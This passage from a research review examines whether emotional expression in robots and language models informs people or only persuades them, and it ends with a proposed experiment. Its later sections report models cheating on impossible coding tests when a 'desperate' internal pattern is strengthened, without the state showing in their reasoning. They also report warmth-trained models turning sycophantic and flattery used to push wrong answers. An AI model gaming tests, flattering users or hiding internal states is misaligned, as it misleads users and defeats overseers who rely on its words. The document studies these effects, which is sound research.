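People in laboratory experiments have agreed to meet a robot, but public robots also affect people who haven't. Heisler and Becker-Asano (2025) found this in *Conversations with Andrea*, when they put a human-looking android in the Mercedes-Benz Museum in Germany for six days in 2023. They gave no advance notice and seated the android, Andrea, at a stone table where visitors normally rest. Andrea talked using ChatGPT 3.5, put a hand to its ear while listening, and yawned if nobody had spoken to it for a while.

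The researchers interviewed 44 visitors. Nine mentioned they had first taken Andrea for a real person. Of the 42 who said whether they had interacted with it, 14 had not, and five of those gave an uncanny feeling as a reason. Such people would be unlikely to volunteer for an experiment with an android, so laboratory ratings of likeability may well exclude them. This study may also have missed some of them, since anyone disturbed enough by Andrea could walk away before the interview. Overall, visitors were positive and rated Andrea's usefulness in the museum at about 7 out of 10.

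The visitors' main complaints were that answers were slow and that Andrea spoke only English, and five described the conversation as unnatural. Newer language models would improve what Andrea says. But only seven visitors mentioned its gestures when describing the encounter, and Heisler and Becker-Asano did not ask what anyone thought the gestures meant. A passer-by might take the yawn as a joke, or as a sign that the robot was free to talk or bored with visitors.

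Bystanders can also confuse the robot. The coffee robot in Pineda and colleagues' study looked for an expression on the largest face in its camera's view and passed it to the language model as the customer's. If a friend leaned in and laughed while the customer was complaining, the robot could respond to the wrong person's mood. On its sociable days, it also answered anything anyone said while a face was visible, without identifying the speaker.

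None of these public or home deployments compared emotional explanations of the robot's own behaviour with plain ones, so they don't show which works better outside the laboratory. They do show that people other than the intended listener often hear what a robot says. When the rescue robot calls its partner over with "I fear he cannot wait", the injured man in the room hears it too. The experiments in the table measured an explanation's effect only on the person it was meant for.

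## Evidence that affective cues can mislead

A robot's emotional expression can lead people to trust it more but make worse decisions. Suppose a robot gives its partner ten pieces of advice, five right and five wrong. With plain explanations, she follows four of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. She also rejects the other three wrong ones, so she makes seven good decisions. With emotional explanations, the robot seems so sincere that she follows all ten pieces of advice instead of six, and only five of her decisions are good.

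The harm from her extra trust depends on how often the robot is right. Throughout the table below, she follows 80% of the robot's correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice when its explanations are plain, and all of its advice when they are emotional.

| Share of advice that is right | Good decisions out of 100 with plain explanations | Good decisions out of 100 with emotional explanations |
|---|---|---|
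| 50% | 70 | 50 |
| 75% | 75 | 75 |
| 90% | 78 | 90 |

A user does better by trusting the robot blindly if it is right more than three-quarters of the time. Wang's rescue agent made no deliberate mistakes and the robot in the coin game broke trust only once, so neither experiment could have revealed the harm in the first row.

### Explanations that persuade whether or not they are right

Most experiments that vary an explanation's style separately from its correctness use on-screen advice, and they vary its persuasiveness more often than its emotion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also read an explanation the model had written in a neutral,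 persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

The type of explanation did not significantly affect how many judgements were right (p = 0.44), but it did affect how often people followed the model (p = 0.03). Explanations increased reliance both when the model was right and when it was wrong. In exploratory analyses, the more persuasive explanations appeared to make people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

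The accuracy result doesn't rule out that people became less critical, because the model was right roughly 70% of the time. If an explanation made people follow an extra 5% of its right predictions and an extra 5% of its wrong ones, they would gain 3.5 good decisions per 100 and lose 1.5. The net gain of two would be hard to detect.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) asked 205 people to rate their trust in an AI's answers to 40 exam-style questions, 30 of which it got wrong. A language model wrote explanations for right and wrong answers in the same range of styles. In the roughly 65% of cases where people said they had based their rating on the explanation, trust averaged 4.59 out of 7 for right answers and 4.53 for wrong ones. When people relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 5.76 and 4.47.

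Part of this contrast comes from how Fan and colleagues divided the ratings. People who know the answer will usually say they used their own knowledge, so the remaining ratings come mostly from people who had little chance of spotting the error. But a rescue partner two rooms away is in the same position. She can't see the injured man, so she depends on the robot's explanation.

In most subject areas, people trusted these explanations less when the tone was emotional or empathetic than when it was neutral. Marusich and colleagues also cite earlier work in which emotionally framed messages persuaded people less than logical ones. These findings are evidence against the worry that any emotional machine will win undeserved trust. They may not apply to robots, though, since a sympathetic tone seems more out of place in an exam answer than in a rescue.

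People can learn to discount bad advice, but they seem to need to know it was bad. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five science and reasoning questions with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

| Did people learn the right answer after each conversation? | Persuaded by the always-right model | Persuaded by the always-wrong model |
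|---|---|---|
| Yes | 67% | 21% |
| No | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues conclude that without feedback, a model's record made no difference to how persuasive it was. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes; it did not build gradually with good advice. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. This suggests that a social appeal can sometimes make bad advice more persuasive, although the researchers did not vary flattery experimentally.

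This kind of feedback is scarce in a real rescue. If the partner ignores a call and moves on, she may never learn whether a man was in the room.

### Feeling informed without being tested

Explanations can also raise trust by making people feel that they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts of how various AI systems reach their predictions, such as a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. Each person saw the charts both with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and trust from 3.76 to 4.01.

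Truss and colleagues measured understanding by asking people whether they agreed with "I understand how the model works", not by testing them, and used a similar single statement for trust. They calculated that perceived understanding accounted for most of the rise in trust, but people rated both at the same time, so the calculation can't show that one caused the other. People who read the explanation of the circuit-board heatmap learned that inspectors who used such heatmaps had caught 93% of defects instead of 82%. This could reasonably make them trust the system more without helping them understand how it works.

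Explanations can increase people's reliance on an AI without measurably improving their understanding of it. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave 236 people an AI's estimates of house prices, with one of three types of explanation or none. One type showed ranges of changes to a house that would have altered the estimate. People who had seen this type were more willing than those without explanations to let the AI value later houses, but only when they could see all the details of the house. No group was significantly better at predicting what the AI would estimate for a new house. The extra reliance was probably sensible, because people tended to make larger errors by themselves, but it didn't come from being able to predict the AI.

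### When a warmer manner changes the answers

The experiments above could vary how advice was delivered without changing whether it was correct. But training a language model to sound warmer can also make it wrong more often, as Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote the models' replies in real conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve the facts, and then trained five models on the rewritten conversations.

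The warmer models made more errors on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, by 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

After training, most of the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply damaged them. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Depending on the conditions, the error rates of these models ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher. Asking a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. One possible reason for the warm models' errors is that people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other, and models learn the two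 habits together from human writing.

The study tested models rather than users, so it doesn't show that anyone believed the wrong answers. But it complicates experiments in which a language model runs both a warm robot and a neutral one, because the two may differ in accuracy as well as warmth. The difference can also favour the warm robot. In Heron and Lau's detective puzzles, the sympathetic robot gave helpful guidance more often. Researchers can avoid such differences by deciding on the advice before adding warmth.

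### What an emotional statement reports

If a robot says "I'm worried about that ceiling," its partner will probably infer that it has detected a risk and that it will be careful. Either inference could be wrong, depending on how the software works.

| How the software works | What the partner can safely infer |
|---|---|
| A designer scripted the sentence for every ceiling | Nothing about this ceiling |
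| A high risk estimate triggers the sentence but does not affect the robot's route | The robot estimates a high risk, but may drive under the ceiling anyway |
| The same estimate triggers the sentence and makes the robot slow down | The robot estimates a high risk and will be careful |
| The estimate makes the robot slow down but triggers no sentence | Nothing, because she gets no warning |

The third case is the only one in which the statement describes a state that affects what the robot does. Such a statement can be honest in this sense whether or not the robot feels anything.

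A programmer can check the code of a robot built on explicit beliefs and desires to see which case applies. A language model has no explicit code for worry, so researchers have to search its internal activity. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studying Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, then extracted the pattern of internal activity typical of each emotion. These patterns respond to more than emotion words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous.

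The researchers then strengthened or weakened the patterns. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed the "desperate" pattern and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. Strengthening the "loving" pattern made the model more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, such as the belief that their paintings predicted the future, while weakening it made the model harsher. This fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found by retraining models.

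The patterns affect the model's behaviour but don't always show in its words. In one example, the model cheated under added desperation while its written reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion, much like the last row of the table. Weakening the "calm" pattern also made it cheat more, but its text included outbursts in capital letters. Someone judging the model by its tone would have noticed a problem only in the second case.

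Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, advises against taking a model's emotional statements at face value. It also argues that training a model to suppress such statements could teach it to hide the underlying state. On this view, designers who made a robot always sound calm might remove a useful warning without making the robot safer.

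Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, and they found no evidence of an emotional state that persists through a conversation. The patterns mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even the study's term "functional emotions" is too strong. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They see no comparable change in how Claude operates, but they would accept a sustained one as evidence of emotion, even in a system without a body or conscious feelings.

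The rescue partner doesn't need to settle whether the robot's state deserves the name "fear", provided that it predicts what the robot will do. But she needs to know whose fear it is. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character, and proposes looking for emotional structure that tracks the system's own history and circumstances.

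### Emotion as a warning

Defenders of emotional expression can reply that a state-based emotion could lower trust when the robot is likely to be wrong. In the example of ten pieces of advice, suppose the robot looks worried when it gives four of the five wrong pieces and one of the five right ones. If the partner rejects advice whenever the robot looks worried, she follows four right pieces and one wrong one, and makes eight good decisions, compared with seven when the explanations were plain. But she follows five pieces of advice instead of six, so a study that compared the robots by how often people relied on them would rank this one last.

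None of the robot experiments described so far has shown this. The experiments with state-based emotion mostly involved learning tasks and did not test whether people relied less on the robot when its advice was likely to be wrong.

The evidence is better for warnings in words and numbers. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. That is encouraging, but the defenders also need to show that reliance drops mainly when the answers are wrong. Marusich and colleagues cite one of their earlier experiments, in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was. This supports telling people about uncertainty, but not necessarily through emotion. A worried face would help only if it depended on the robot's state, added something to plain words, and the robot's partner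 could read it easily without mistaking it for a reaction to them.

### An experiment that could decide

To separate the effects of information and expressiveness, an experiment could give people the same advice from a robot with state-based emotion, scrambled emotion or no emotion. The state-based robot would look worried whenever its software had low confidence in its advice. The scrambled robot would look worried equally often but at random moments, so its expressions would not help people tell which advice to doubt. If people did better with the state-based robot than with the scrambled one, the likely reason would be the information in its expressions. The difference between scrambled emotion and no emotion would show the effect of expressiveness alone.

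In each version, half of the participants should get a reliable robot (right 90% of the time, say) and half an unreliable one (right 50% of the time). Otherwise, blind trust could look like good judgement, as it does in the bottom row of the first table. People should also respond differently to the same expression depending on which robot shows it. Suppose both robots look worried when giving 80% of their wrong advice and 20% of their right advice. When the unreliable robot looks worried, its advice is wrong four times out of five, so people should reject it. The reliable robot's advice is still right more than two thirds of the time when it looks worried, so people who can't check it should usually follow it.

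The experimenters would have to control feedback, given what Jones and colleagues found. People can't learn what a worried face predicts unless they find out which advice was wrong. But if they always find out immediately, they may learn to judge the robot without looking at its face. A training phase with feedback, followed by a test phase without it, would let people learn the signal and then make them use it.

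In the test phase, people would decide whether to follow each piece of advice, with money at stake. The experimenters would count how often people followed right advice and, separately, how often they followed wrong advice. People would also predict what the robot would do in new situations, as Röber and colleagues asked people to predict an AI's estimates. The TOROS questionnaire from Angelopoulos and colleagues could then show whether scrambled emotion makes people feel they understand a robot whose actions they can't predict.

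| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| With state-based emotion, people follow less wrong advice than with scrambled emotion, follow as much right advice, and predict the robot better | Emotion informs people |
| With either kind of emotion, people follow more right and wrong advice than with none, and predict the robot no better | Emotion only makes the robot more persuasive |
| With either kind of emotion, people follow less right and wrong advice than with none | Worried faces make people cautious in general |
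| All three versions produce similar results | Emotion has little effect on either outcome in this task |

With 100 people in each of the six groups, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two of them. Testing whether the benefit of emotion differs by that much between the reliable and unreliable robots would take about 200 people per group, or 1,200 in total. This is realistic online, where Lu and colleagues recruited 1,074 people for their study of apologies, but it would be difficult with a physical robot.

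To test whether the emotion itself was necessary, the experimenters could add a robot with a neutral face and a light marked "low confidence" that turns on whenever the state-based robot would look worried.
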